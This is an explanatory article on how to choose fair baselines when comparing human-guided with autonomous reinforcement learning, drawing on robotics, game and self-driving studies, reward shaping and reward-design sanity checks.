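# Fair baselines for comparing human-in-the-loop learning with autonomous learning

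## What is being compared, and what is a baseline for?

In human-in-the-loop learning, a person supplies feedback, labels, demonstrations or corrections while a machine-learning system trains. An autonomous learner trains without such input, although people may have designed its reward, reset its robot or supplied data beforehand. Many papers in robotics and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a numerical reward) report that the human-guided learner performs better, often by a wide margin. How much of that margin comes from the human's input depends on what the autonomous learner was given.

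*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports training a robot arm to push a plug into a socket about 15 cm away. The first method was SERL, a software package for reinforcement learning on physical robots. The robot was given 20 recorded demonstrations and then left to practise alone. After eight minutes of training, it succeeded in 0 of 50 test attempts. HIL-SERL extends SERL with a person who watches the robot and takes over when it gets stuck or wanders off. With 20 demonstrations and a person correcting it, the robot reached 50 out of 50 in eight minutes.

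The robot that practised "alone" still had some help, because people marked by hand whether each training attempt had succeeded. They also did this in the runs with corrections, so the marking cannot explain the gap.

### Policy, reward, return

The robot learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the situation consists of two camera images plus readings of the gripper's position, speed and contact forces, and an action is a small shift and rotation of the gripper. An episode is one attempt at the task, and it ends when the plug is in or after 300 steps. A reward is a number that the learner receives after a step, here 1 for full insertion and 0 otherwise.

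The learner tries to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, give the standard form:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward after the next step, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.97. One demonstration they recorded took 99 steps, so its return is about 0.05 (0.97 to the power 98). A policy they later trained from it took 54 steps, for a return of about 0.20, so the discount favours speed. But an episode where the plug stops a millimetre short has a return of 0, the same as one where the arm never came near the socket. This reward is sparse, whereas a dense reward would give credit for progress at most steps. The choice between the two can bias a comparison even before a human is involved.

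A learning curve plots performance against training time, steps or episodes. The 0 out of 50 is a single point on SERL's curve. On a USB plug, SERL had reached 20 out of 50 after eight minutes, but we can't tell from that count alone how it would have done after twenty. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, recommends publishing the curve together with the time a method needs to reach a chosen threshold, because two methods can reach the same final performance even if one needed ten times as much practice. The HIL-SERL figure of eight minutes is a time to threshold, the shortest training time that gave 50 out of 50.

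### Four kinds of human input

With scalar feedback, a trainer watches the learner and scores what it just did, often with one button for good and another for bad. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, point out that the trainer only has to judge the behaviour and need not be able to perform it. Each click concerns one recent action, and some clicks are wrong. A method called Advise models the errors explicitly. Suppose the trainer is right with probability C and has marked an action as right Δ more times than as wrong. Advise then gives the action the probability

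C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If C is 0.8, one net approval gives 0.80 and two give 0.94. That applies to only one action in one situation, so a task with many situations needs either many clicks or a model that generalises from them. Trainers also tend to praise an action while it is new and stop once it is routine, so the same behaviour can earn different scores at different times.

Preferences take less work for the trainer to give. The trainer watches two clips of the learner's behaviour, typically one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The algorithm then fits a reward function whose totals over the clips predict those choices, and trains the policy on that function. Each choice carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show which moment of a clip mattered. The saving in labour is still large. In work that Zhang and colleagues review, the human feedback amounted to as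 little as 1% of the learner's actions.

A demonstration provides far more information, because each time step pairs a situation with the action a person chose. Twenty demonstrations of 99 steps each would supply almost 2,000 such pairs. However, the person must be able to do the task, and a learner that only imitates picks up the person's habits. In *SHaRe-RL*, Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) noticed that people steering a robot with a SpaceMouse (a puck that controls movement in six directions) line up one axis at a time, while a robot could correct several at once. Extra demonstrations also tend to add less as the success rate rises, which motivates *Mulligan* (2026), a strategy for collecting robot data.

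Interventions put the human's effort where the learner is in trouble. In Stranghöner and colleagues' system, the SpaceMouse movement replaces the policy's action while the operator holds down a button. The learner gets a partial demonstration in a situation that its own behaviour produced, which a demonstration recorded beforehand may never reach. The timing is also informative, since a takeover implies that the preceding steps were going badly. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both signals. It trains on the human's actions and also lowers the estimated value of up to ten robot actions that came just before the takeover.

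A human correction is not always better than the action it replaces. In the user study for *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in at a sensible time, when progress had stalled, but their action beat the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, according to a reference estimate of long-run value. Poole and Lee call it a core assumption of the field that human input often carries more information than an ordinary reward. That assumption is reasonable, and an experiment with the right control can test it.

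### The baseline as a control

Bista calls a baseline "an experimental control", and medicine has the most developed account of what a control does. The US Food and Drug Administration's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines the purpose of a control group as separating the outcomes caused by a treatment from those caused by anything else. The groups should therefore match in everything that could affect the outcome except the treatment. In a human-in-the-loop experiment, the treatment is the human input.

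The guidance also prefers a concurrent control, which the same investigators run in the same trial, over results from elsewhere. Two robotics studies show why. HIL-SERL scored 50 out of 50 on plug insertion in tests by Liu and colleagues, but 0% in tests by Luo and colleagues. Both teams may well have run it competently, but their setups differed. Liu and colleagues used a fixed starting position with the plug already in the gripper, while Luo and colleagues varied the start and had the robot pick the plug up from a table first. A score copied from either paper would have been useless as a baseline in the other lab.

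Their own method reached 91.7% on the same task. They gave all methods the same 20 demonstrations, range of starting positions and pretraining budget, so this is a careful comparison of ways to involve a person. But every method received human corrections, so the comparison gives no evidence on whether to involve a person at all.

### Three questions, three controls

"Does the human help?" can mean at least three things, and papers often merge them.

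The comparison can test whether human input helps a particular algorithm. The control is then the same learner with the human removed and everything else unchanged. Comparing SERL with HIL-SERL comes close to this, and on the plug task, at eight minutes, human input clearly helps. That result holds only for that learner, because an algorithm that explores badly leaves a lot of room for a person to help.

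A lab deciding how to spend its money needs to know something else, namely whether human input helps more than the same resources would if it spent them another way. Here the control is the same learner with an equal total budget, and the total has to include the operator. Someone who stands over a robot for eight minutes could have recorded more demonstrations, or the lab could have paid for a longer run or a better search for settings. Liu and colleagues gave SERL the same number of training minutes as its automated rival, which is a different thing. The same goes for *UniIntervene++* (2026), a system that automates part of the operator's job: its authors matched rewards, prior data and robot-interaction budget across methods "wherever applicable", and human time is not on the list. (How to price that time is a hard problem in itself.)

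*Mulligan* instead fixes the supervised budget and changes how it is used. The method chooses each round's starting positions based on the policy's performance so far. Combined with a learned rule for choosing among actions, it beat HG-DAgger, an established correction-based method, by 10 to 34 percentage points on real tasks. Because the learning method also changed, the gain cannot be attributed entirely to the starting positions.

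The broadest claim is that the whole human-guided system beats the best autonomous one. Testing this claim requires the strongest known autonomous method as the control, even if the two systems share no code. The control must also be well tuned. The FDA warns that a drug may look inferior because investigators gave too low a dose, and poor tuning can make a baseline look inferior in the same way.

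Liu and colleagues' experiment included a candidate for this role. Their own method, AutoSERL, replaces the operator with rules derived from one demonstration. When the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the demonstrated path, the software steers it back, unless the nearest point of the path lies behind it. When the gripper stalls near the socket, the software moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the policy completes an episode with fewer than ten of these corrections, the software stops making them permanently. AutoSERL reached 50 out of 50 on the plug in eight minutes, the same as HIL-SERL with a person. So corrections greatly improved SERL's results, and a person did not have to supply them.

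On the other five tasks, HIL-SERL was faster at inserting the USB plug (six minutes against eight), the two methods tied at opening a drawer, and AutoSERL was faster at hanging up three kinds of object (35 minutes against 70 for a spoon). These results warrant some caution because the human-guided method was the baseline, and the researchers had an incentive to show that their automated method could match it. They also had to choose the recovery points by hand, and the starting positions did not vary.

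Two methods can also tie because the test is too easy to show a difference between them. The FDA calls the ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one "assay sensitivity", and a trial that finds two treatments equal has to establish it separately. On the plug task, SERL scored 0 out of 50 in the same eight minutes, which shows that the test can distinguish between methods. This is a good reason to run several controls in one experiment.

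### How else the arms can differ

Stranghöner and colleagues compared several methods on the task of inserting an industrial connector with 0.2 to 0.4 mm of clearance, giving each method three hours of training. "Structure" in the table means that engineers scripted the routine parts and left only the final insertion to learning.

| Method | Success | Structure | Demonstrations | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
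| SHaRe-RL, full system | 100% | yes | yes | yes |
| SHaRe-RL without corrections | 45% | yes | yes | no |
| SHaRe-RL without corrections or demonstrations | 35% | yes | no | no |
| HIL-SERL | 65% | no | yes | yes |
| SAC, a standard autonomous algorithm, with dense reward | 5% | no | no | no |
| Random actions | 5% | – | – | – |

Removing only the human corrections lowers the success rate by 55 points, which is still a big effect. The full system's 95-point lead over SAC overstates the effect of the corrections because it also reflects the scripted structure, the demonstrations, a different reward and a different set of actions, since SAC had to control six directions of movement and the structured learner only three. SAC also did no better than random actions, so it is a poor proxy for the best that autonomous learning can do. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025),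 a set of guidelines from the COSEAL research network, recommends random baselines because they are easy to run and often relevant, and the one here is worth including. The smaller gaps are less reliable. With two training runs per method and 20 test attempts, the difference between 45% and 35% is only two attempts.

The two sides of a comparison can differ in at least five ways besides the human. The reward can differ in how often it arrives and what it measures. SAC's dense reward, for example, tracked only the vertical distance to the target, which is little help in turning a connector the right way round. Prior data can differ, as when one learner starts with 20 demonstrations and another with none. Tuning can differ because authors usually know their own method best. This matters because popular algorithms are sensitive to their settings and implementation details, as Patterson, Neumann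 and colleagues stress in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Training time can differ, and even when it is equal, the stopping point can favour the method that improves faster at the start. The range of tasks can also favour one side, since a human-guided method may do better than its rival with a USB plug but worse with a spoon.

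## Does the human help, or is the baseline's reward too sparse?

A learner that works by trial and error has to succeed by chance before it can learn anything from a sparse reward. How long that takes depends on how far away the goal is and how serious the consequences of a mistake are.

In a corridor with the goal 20 cells from the start and a wall behind the start, an untrained policy that steps forward or back with equal probability needs 420 steps on average to reach the goal. If episodes end after 300 steps, as on the plug task, it reaches the goal in nearly half of them. If any step back instead returns the learner to the start, it needs 20 forward steps in a row. That takes 2²¹ − 2 steps on average, or about 2.1 million, and only about one 300-step episode in 7,400 reaches the goal. Robot manipulation often resembles the second corridor, since a robot that drops a part has to pick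 it up again.

A trainer who approves of each forward step gives the learner 20 useful signals on the way to the goal. This learner differs from one without a trainer in having both a person's help and a dense reward. If it performs better, a dense reward written by an engineer might have worked just as well.

### One task, two reward schedules

Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance*, ran an experiment that separates the two differences. The task was to land a simulated spacecraft by firing its thrusters. In the standard version, the learner receives a reward at every step for its motion relative to the landing pad. In the sparse version, the researchers withheld these rewards and gave the learner their total at the end of the episode, so only the timing changed.

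The autonomous learner was DDPG, a standard algorithm for tasks with continuous actions. The human-guided method, Cycle-of-Learning, first trains on human demonstrations and then keeps drawing a quarter of each training batch from them. With the dense reward, DDPG started out worse than a policy that only imitated the demonstrations. It roughly matched Cycle-of-Learning after about a million steps, but lost much of that gain after four million. With the sparse reward, DDPG made effectively no progress throughout training, while Cycle-of-Learning did about as well as it had with the dense reward.

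The demonstrations made learning faster and more stable when the reward was dense, but when it was sparse, the agent learned only with them. Someone who saw only the sparse experiment would conclude that DDPG cannot land the craft. The researchers ran each method only three times, so the averages are rough. Over training with the dense reward, Cycle-of-Learning averaged 262 and DDPG averaged 153, with a standard error of 69 on the DDPG figure. But the difference between DDPG's results with dense and sparse rewards is much too large for this uncertainty to matter.

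In this case the sparsity was artificial. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of methods that add to a learner's reward, recommends reporting such tasks separately from tasks that are sparse by design. The distinction also matters for baselines, because withholding a good dense reward that already exists handicaps the autonomous learner. If nobody knows how to write a good dense reward, a sparse baseline may be the only realistic option.

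### GUIDE and its 50 trainers

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested real-time human feedback with 50 adult trainers, many more than most earlier studies, which often had fewer than ten. The trainers had no knowledge of the algorithms or the tasks, and their only job was to judge how well the learner was doing.

There were three tasks. In Find Treasure, the learner moves through a maze and sees only the parts it has already explored. In 1v1 Hide-and-Seek, it chases an opponent that follows fixed rules for running away. Both tasks give a reward of +10 for reaching the target and −1 for each step. The third task is a modified version of the Atari game Bowling, in which the reward after each roll is the number of pins that fell.

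The maze reward counts as sparse even though there is a penalty at every step, because the penalty is the same whichever way the learner goes. A quick success scores higher than a slow one, but two failures of the same length score the same. A failed episode of Find Treasure lasts 15 seconds, so a learner that keeps failing gets about 40 attempts in ten minutes, with no signal in any of them about whether it was getting closer to the goal.

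The guided learner gets much more to work with. A trainer moves the mouse over a panel to rate the current behaviour on a continuous scale from −1 to 1. The software shifts the ratings back in time to allow for the trainer's reaction (by one second in the mazes and two in Bowling) and adds them to the ordinary reward:

r(t) = r_human(t) + r_environment(t)

The recorded data contain about two ratings per second, or roughly 1,200 in a ten-minute session. During the session, a neural network learns to predict the ratings. After ten minutes the person leaves, and the network supplies the ratings for another ten minutes of training. The guided learner therefore has a dense reward for all 20 minutes.

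Two of the baselines, DDPG and SAC, learned only from the environment's reward throughout. GUIDE uses DDPG as its learning algorithm, so plain DDPG is a good control in most other respects. The third baseline was an updated version of Deep TAMER, an earlier method for learning from human ratings. It had the same amount of human time as GUIDE but did not use the environment's reward.

On the two maze tasks, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 points higher than DDPG's and up to 50 points higher than Deep TAMER's. It also matched the autonomous baselines in less than half the training time. GUIDE did best with trainers who scored well on a set of cognitive tests, but its average over all 50 trainers was still much higher than DDPG's. On Bowling, all the methods performed about equally, with GUIDE slightly ahead.

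Zhang, Ji and colleagues give the least attention to their most informative comparison. On the maze tasks, they also trained a learner on a dense reward they had written themselves, given for exploring while the target was out of sight and for getting closer once it was visible. They call this learner an upper bound for their method because experts had engineered its reward, which had no noise or delay. They plot its learning curves, but in their discussion they give no success rate for it and say only that agents trained by the highest-scoring people came closer to it. That puts an autonomous learner with a dense reward ahead of the human-guided one. The 30-point gain is therefore over a learner with no dense reward, and should not be read as a gain over autonomous learning in general.

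The researchers' own analysis of exploration supports the same conclusion. They measured how much of the maze in Find Treasure the learner had uncovered at each step of an episode. After two minutes of feedback, the guided learners explored faster than DDPG, but by the end of training the two explored at a similar rate. People seem to have mainly taught the learner to explore sooner, and the hand-written reward also encouraged exploration.

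### Why the advantage on Bowling disappeared

Comparisons against baselines with sparse rewards go back at least to *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), which tested only the Atari game Bowling. Nine people each spent 15 minutes rating an agent that played from screen images. The resulting agents beat their trainers' average score after seven minutes and an expert player's after 15. Two autonomous algorithms, Double DQN and A3C, learned nothing useful from the game's own score in the same 15 minutes.

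This comparison alone shows little, because 15 minutes at about 20 steps per second is only 18,000 steps. Algorithms of this kind normally train for 50 to 100 million, which would take one to two months of play at that speed. But Warnell and colleagues also cite published results in which several autonomous methods scored only 35 to 70 out of a possible 270 even after full-length training. They suspect that the sparse reward was to blame.

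The trainers gave a rating about every 25 steps, and the software credited it to everything the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, or about 76 steps. Each step therefore received credit from three ratings on average. But the trainers tended to wait until they had seen how many pins fell before rating the throw, so much of the information in their ratings must already have been in the score.

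Deep TAMER applied each rating to the last four seconds of play and learned to predict it directly, whereas the autonomous algorithms had to infer which of many earlier actions had produced the score. Deep TAMER also started with an image-processing network pretrained on frames from random play. A natural control would keep this network and the four-second window but replace the person's ratings with the pin count. Warnell and colleagues did not include this control, so their experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from human judgement and how much from a better way of assigning credit.

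The version of Bowling in *GUIDE* partly fills the gap. One action sets the ball's starting position, the point where it begins to curve and the direction of the curve. Each action is then scored by its pin count, so the reward is no longer sparse in the sense that matters, and plain DDPG did nearly as well as the human-guided learner. This suggests that the human's advantage came largely from making up for a sparse reward, but it does not establish it, because the algorithms had also changed and the task had become simpler.

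### A dense reward that doesn't change the task

Giving the baseline a dense reward is risky because the learner may pursue the extra reward instead of the task. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recount a well-known case in which a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded for approaching the goal but was not penalized for moving away.

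The slides present a paper of the same name, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which shows how to avoid this. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each situation s that expresses how promising it is. For a move from s to s′, the learner then receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. In the corridor, let Φ be minus the number of cells to the goal, and let γ be 0.97. Ten cells from the goal, a step forward earns 0.97 × (−9) + 10 = 1.27, and a step back earns 0.97 × (−11) + 10 = −0.67. The learner now gets a useful signal from its very first move.

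The best policy stays the same because the extra rewards cancel when added up. Over an episode of T steps from s₀ to s_T, their discounted sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero at the goal, an episode that reaches it collects a total shaping reward of exactly −Φ(s₀), which is 20 in the corridor, whether the learner walks straight there or takes detours. If the learner wanders forever, the first term shrinks to zero and the total is again 20. Since every policy gains the same amount, their ranking depends only on the original reward. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other transformation can make a worse policy look best unless one assumes more about the task.

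Human ratings come with no such guarantee. If a trainer in Find Treasure is pleased with the learner and keeps the rating at +1, the rating cancels the −1 penalty for each step, and the learner has much less incentive to finish quickly. Zhang, Ji and colleagues describe their method as a form of interactive reward shaping, but a person's ratings need not be differences in a potential. This doesn't invalidate their results, because they tested the final policies on success rate, not on the ratings. But an objection that dense rewards alter the task's original reward would apply to the human arm first.

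Potential-based shaping gives experimenters a principled dense baseline, and Bahrpeyma recommends including the best available fixed potential whenever a paper claims that a changing signal was necessary. For Find Treasure, the potential could increase with the explored share of the maze until the target comes into view, and then with closeness to the target. The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but the learner may not find that policy any sooner, so a poorly chosen potential may not help. The potential also has to be zero wherever an episode can end, which is easy to get wrong when a program learns the potential instead of an engineer writing it.

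### When is a sparse baseline fair?

The argument for the sparse baseline is that a good dense reward takes a lot of work to design and is sometimes unavailable. An engineer has to know the task well and use trial and error to find a formula that works. The formula may also need information that only a simulator provides, such as the exact position of an object hidden from the robot's camera. A bad formula doesn't help, as SAC's failure on the connector task showed. Replacing all this work with ten minutes of ratings from untrained people would be a valuable result, and *GUIDE* makes a fair case for it.

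It is also a claim about replacing a dense reward, so testing it requires comparison with a dense reward. The researchers had already written one for the GUIDE mazes.

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) provides the best evidence that human ratings can do more than stand in for such a formula. It reused the recordings of the 50 trainers and changed only what happens after the person leaves. These ratings had also drifted over time, with nearly identical behaviour often earning very different scores. Ji and Chen therefore compared ratings only within windows of about five seconds. Ten ratings in a window yield 45 pairs, and a pair counts as a tie if its ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. They trained a separate reward model on each trainer's pairs. In a further variant, all 50 models voted on each pair, and a final reward model learned from the share of votes.

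After ten minutes of human guidance and 50 more minutes of training, the voting variant beat the hand-written dense reward on both maze tasks. The dense reward was therefore not the upper bound it was supposed to be, and the ratings apparently contained useful information that the formula lacked. It is less clear how well this generalizes to other dense rewards, because Ji and Chen compared against only one formula. Their winning reward also used 500 minutes of ratings per maze task, more than a working day, which an engineer could have spent improving the formula. Without voting, results across all 50 trainers on Find Treasure were slightly worse than with the original GUIDE.

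These experiments differ in which combinations of reward and guidance they included:

| Experiment | Sparse reward alone | Dense reward alone | Sparse reward and human | Dense reward and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnell and colleagues | yes | no | no (ratings only) | no |
| Zhang, Ji and colleagues | yes | mazes only | yes | no |
| Ji and Chen | yes | mazes only | yes | no |
| Goecks and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes |

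If a human-guided learner beats one trained on a sparse reward, the person supplied information the reward lacked, but may not have been the best source of it. If it matches a learner trained on a dense reward, people can substitute for the engineer who writes the reward, and the choice between them comes down to cost. Beating the dense-reward learner supports a stronger claim, provided that someone seriously tried to write a good dense reward. A lab that already has a dense reward needs the comparison in the last column to learn whether a person adds anything further, which neither GUIDE experiment can show.

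### Reporting a floor and a ceiling

*Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation* (Liuchen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much easier a result is to interpret with a reference point on either side. In this study of simulated surgery, the feedback comes from a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text, but the same design would work with people. The model looks at a series of images from a recorded attempt and identifies the furthest stage the robot reached, such as grasping or lifting, and when it got there. The learner then receives extra reward for the actions around that moment.

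Averaged over five tasks, with eight training runs per condition, the success rate was 12.3% with the sparse reward alone, 75.2% with the feedback, and 88.6% when the simulator supplied the true stages for the same recordings. The feedback therefore raised the success rate by 62.9 points, about 82% of the 76.3-point gain from the true stages. The vision-language model's mistakes account for the remaining 13.4 points. A rival method that scored the same camera views with an older model, CLIP, reached 52.1%, about half of the gain from the true stages. If *GUIDE* had reported a success rate for its dense reward, readers could have made the same calculation for human ratings.

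The baseline is weaker than it should be, however, because the learners with feedback also had the recorded attempts to learn from, which came from a policy trained on a dense reward using privileged information from the simulator. In further tests on needle-picking, copying all the recorded attempts indiscriminately gave 30.2% success. Adding hindsight experience replay, a standard technique that treats whatever position the robot reached as the goal, gave 56.8% with no feedback from the vision-language model. The full method reached 86.8%, so on this task the feedback added about 30 points over a strong alternative that used the same recordings.

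Liuchen and colleagues also repeated the needle-picking test with recordings from a policy trained only on the sparse reward. The full method then scored 74.0% and hindsight replay 52.6%. A dense reward had helped indirectly, through the recordings, even though the final learner never received it. The ceiling also shows only what perfect labels could achieve with these recordings, and a learner trained directly on a good dense reward might do better or worse.

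## What if the reward function and its weights are not reported?

A hand-written dense reward is usually a sum of several terms. For a self-driving car, it might add points for speed and subtract points for collisions and jerky steering:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures one aspect of the driving, and each weight w sets how much that aspect counts. Two rewards with the same terms but different weights define different tasks. A reader who doesn't know the weights can't rebuild the baseline or interpret a score measured in reward.

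Suppose a paper scores driving policies by their speed minus w times their collisions per run. Policy A has a speed of 8 and 0.05 collisions per run. Policy B has a speed of 10 and 0.10 collisions per run.

| w | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| 40 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

B scores higher when w is below 40, and A scores higher when it is above 40. If the paper reports only that B scored higher, that result reflects the choice of w as much as the driving. If it reports speeds and collisions separately, readers can apply whatever weight they think is right. They may not need one, since a policy with a speed of 10 and 0.05 collisions would beat both A and B at any positive w.

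The weights matter even more in training. Suppose A is the human-guided learner, B is an autonomous learner trained with w = 10, and B has twice as many collisions. B still scores higher than A on the reward it was trained with, and with w = 100 it might have learned to drive like A without any help. People who take over the driving also have their own implicit weights, and most of them probably penalize collisions heavily. The gap in collisions could therefore come from human skill or from a different w. To find out, someone has to retrain the baseline with other weights, which requires knowing the original ones.

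### What driving papers report

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars. They included all 13 papers they could find on the subject at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and six more from respected venues that focus on autonomous driving. They arbitrarily picked ten of the 19 for close study and wrote to the authors for missing details.

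Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described its reward function, its discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. Knox and colleagues got the missing details for the other nine from their authors. Eight teams also explained how they designed their reward. All eight wrote a weighted sum, trained a learner on it, and adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the learner drove well enough.

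This kind of trial and error biases comparisons. If researchers adjust a reward until one algorithm does well, later comparisons on that reward will tend to favour that algorithm. So in a human-in-the-loop study, it matters whether the researchers settled on the weights while running their own method or the baseline.

Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

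| Check | Sign of trouble | Driving papers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, instead of for results | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, none with a stated guarantee among the 8 studied closely |
| Order of preference | A clearly worse trip earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours driving at a crash rate people would not accept | 9 of 9 |
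| Loopholes | The learner collects reward without doing the task properly | No blatant cases, one mild one |
| Missing terms | The reward ignores something that matters, such as passenger comfort | Not counted |
| Redundant terms | Two terms count the same outcome | Not counted |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the learner does well | 8 of 8 |
| Incomplete description | Readers lack part of the problem specification | 9 of 10 |

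The second check compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation scored the crash higher.

The third check works out the crash rate at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use an example in which a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. If p is the probability of success, driving breaks even with parking when

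10p − 50(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 5/6. This reward therefore favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. A penalty of 50 may have sounded strict to whoever chose it. None of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one of them was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

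Lenient collision penalties have a practical purpose. A learner that still drives badly may respond to a realistic penalty by refusing to move, and then it learns nothing. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Their survey is small and covers only one field, and their suspicion that trial-and-error design is common elsewhere rests on informal conversations. Still, the survey shows that published rewards can have serious flaws that readers could find by hand if the papers reported the numbers.

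### Hug-DRL: four terms and no weights

The same gaps appear in work on human guidance. In *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated car to change lanes and overtake. In their method, Hug-DRL, a person can take over the steering wheel at any time. The learner then imitates the person's steering only to the extent that it estimates the person's action to be better than its own. The autonomous baseline was TD3, the standard algorithm on which Hug-DRL is built.

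The reward has four terms, which penalise getting close to the edge of the road or the vehicle ahead, sharp or sudden steering, and failure. Wu and colleagues give a formula for each term, but neither the preprint nor its supplement gives a value for any of the four weights. The supplement does list the learning rates, the network layer sizes and the model of the steering wheel.

In the main experiment, ten people each trained Hug-DRL and two earlier human-guided methods, and the researchers ran TD3 ten times without human guidance. All four methods used the same reward, which is the right way to compare them. The researchers then tested the policies in five traffic scenarios not used in training.

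| Method | Human guidance | Average reward in training | Success in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hug-DRL | yes | −0.488 | 100% |
| IA-RL | yes | −0.550 | 65.3% |
| HI-RL | yes | −0.586 | 76.9% |
| TD3 | no | −0.597 | 84.6% |

The autonomous baseline, TD3, has the lowest training reward but a higher test success rate than two of the three human-guided methods. Wu and colleagues suggest that some poor human actions disturbed the training of IA-RL and HI-RL and made them less robust. The training score may also overstate how well the guided methods perform, because it covers the whole session, and people steered for about 15% of the steps with this type of supervision. Or the reward may give weight to something other than finishing the drive, such as smooth steering, which readers can't check without the weights. The change in ranking is also uncertain. The percentages are consistent with 26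 test drives per method, in which case TD3 beat HI-RL by only two drives.

Wu and colleagues also report that Hug-DRL's final reward was 31.9% better than the baseline's. Percentages like this mean little, because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. On the training averages in the table, Hug-DRL's lead over TD3 is 18%. Adding 1 to every score would raise that lead to 27% without changing the driving.

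Scores are hard to compare even within the study. In a further experiment, the same ten people trained Hug-DRL again, this time with continuous supervision and an extra shaping term in the reward. The average score was −0.21 instead of −0.49. Wu and colleagues do not state whether the score includes the shaping term, so it is unclear how much better the car drove.

The choice of reward may also have hurt the baseline. Wu and colleagues describe their basic reward as still sparse and warn that a learner can easily get stuck with it. They tried adding a bonus for distance covered and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, but only on Hug-DRL, where neither made a significant difference. That tells us little about TD3, which had no human to correct it and so had more to gain from a better reward. As printed, the distance bonus also isn't the safe kind of shaping it was meant to be, because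 at every step it rewards the whole distance covered so far. Ng and colleagues' guarantee requires rewarding only the change since the last step.

### PHIL: what a reader can do with the numbers

The same team's next method, PHIL, also learns from takeovers but replays the most useful human actions more often. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tests it on a left turn across traffic and on a congested highway. For the training comparisons, a program trained to imitate human drivers stood in for the person.

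Wu and colleagues do report their reward values. Finishing the task adds 10 and a collision subtracts 10. On the left turn, each step also subtracts the difference between the car's speed and a target of 5 metres per second. On the highway, a steering term replaces the speed term. The guided learners lose another 10 whenever the simulated driver takes over. Wu and colleagues do not explain how they chose these values, or which method they were running when they chose them. They say only that many settings would be reasonable and that theirs is meant to provide a fair basis for comparison.

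When the numbers are printed, a reader can apply the second sanity check. A stationary car is 5 metres per second below the target speed, so it loses 5 points per 0.1-second step. Waiting for two steps loses as many points as a collision. A car that waits one second for a gap and then completes the turn loses at least 40 points before discounting, while one that drives into traffic at the target speed loses 10. If the experiments used the printed formula, the autonomous baseline had a strong incentive not to wait. The guided learners had the same incentive, but they also copied a driver who was not trying to maximise this reward. Some of the benefit of guidance may therefore have come from correcting a badly weighted reward.

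However, the printed formula may not exactly match the one Wu and colleagues ran. Its steering term has no minus sign, so it would reward the frequent steering that they say it discourages. They link to their code, which a reader would have to check before rebuilding the baseline.

Because of the takeover penalty, the guided learners and the baseline trained on different rewards. Wu and colleagues sensibly leave the penalty out of the scores they report. They also offer a proof that the penalty doesn't change the best policy. The proof assumes that the person always takes over when the next situation would be unacceptable, and they concede that real people are not that consistent. The proof has another gap, because a potential that falls when the car enters a bad situation has to rise again when the car leaves it. The learner should then get the lost points back, but their formula doesn't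 include this.

The details that Knox and colleagues found missing elsewhere also matter here. Both of the team's papers give a discount factor of 0.95, but the car acts 20 times a second in the Hug-DRL study and ten times a second in the PHIL study. A reward one second away therefore keeps 36% of its value in the first study and 60% in the second. Someone who copied the discount factor but not the time step would train a driver that gives future rewards more weight, or less, than the original did.

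As in the earlier study, the baseline looked worse in training than in testing. TD3 struggled to improve during training on the left turn, but its test success rate was competitive with those of the two older human-guided methods. PHIL did best in both training and testing.

### How hard is it to choose the weights?

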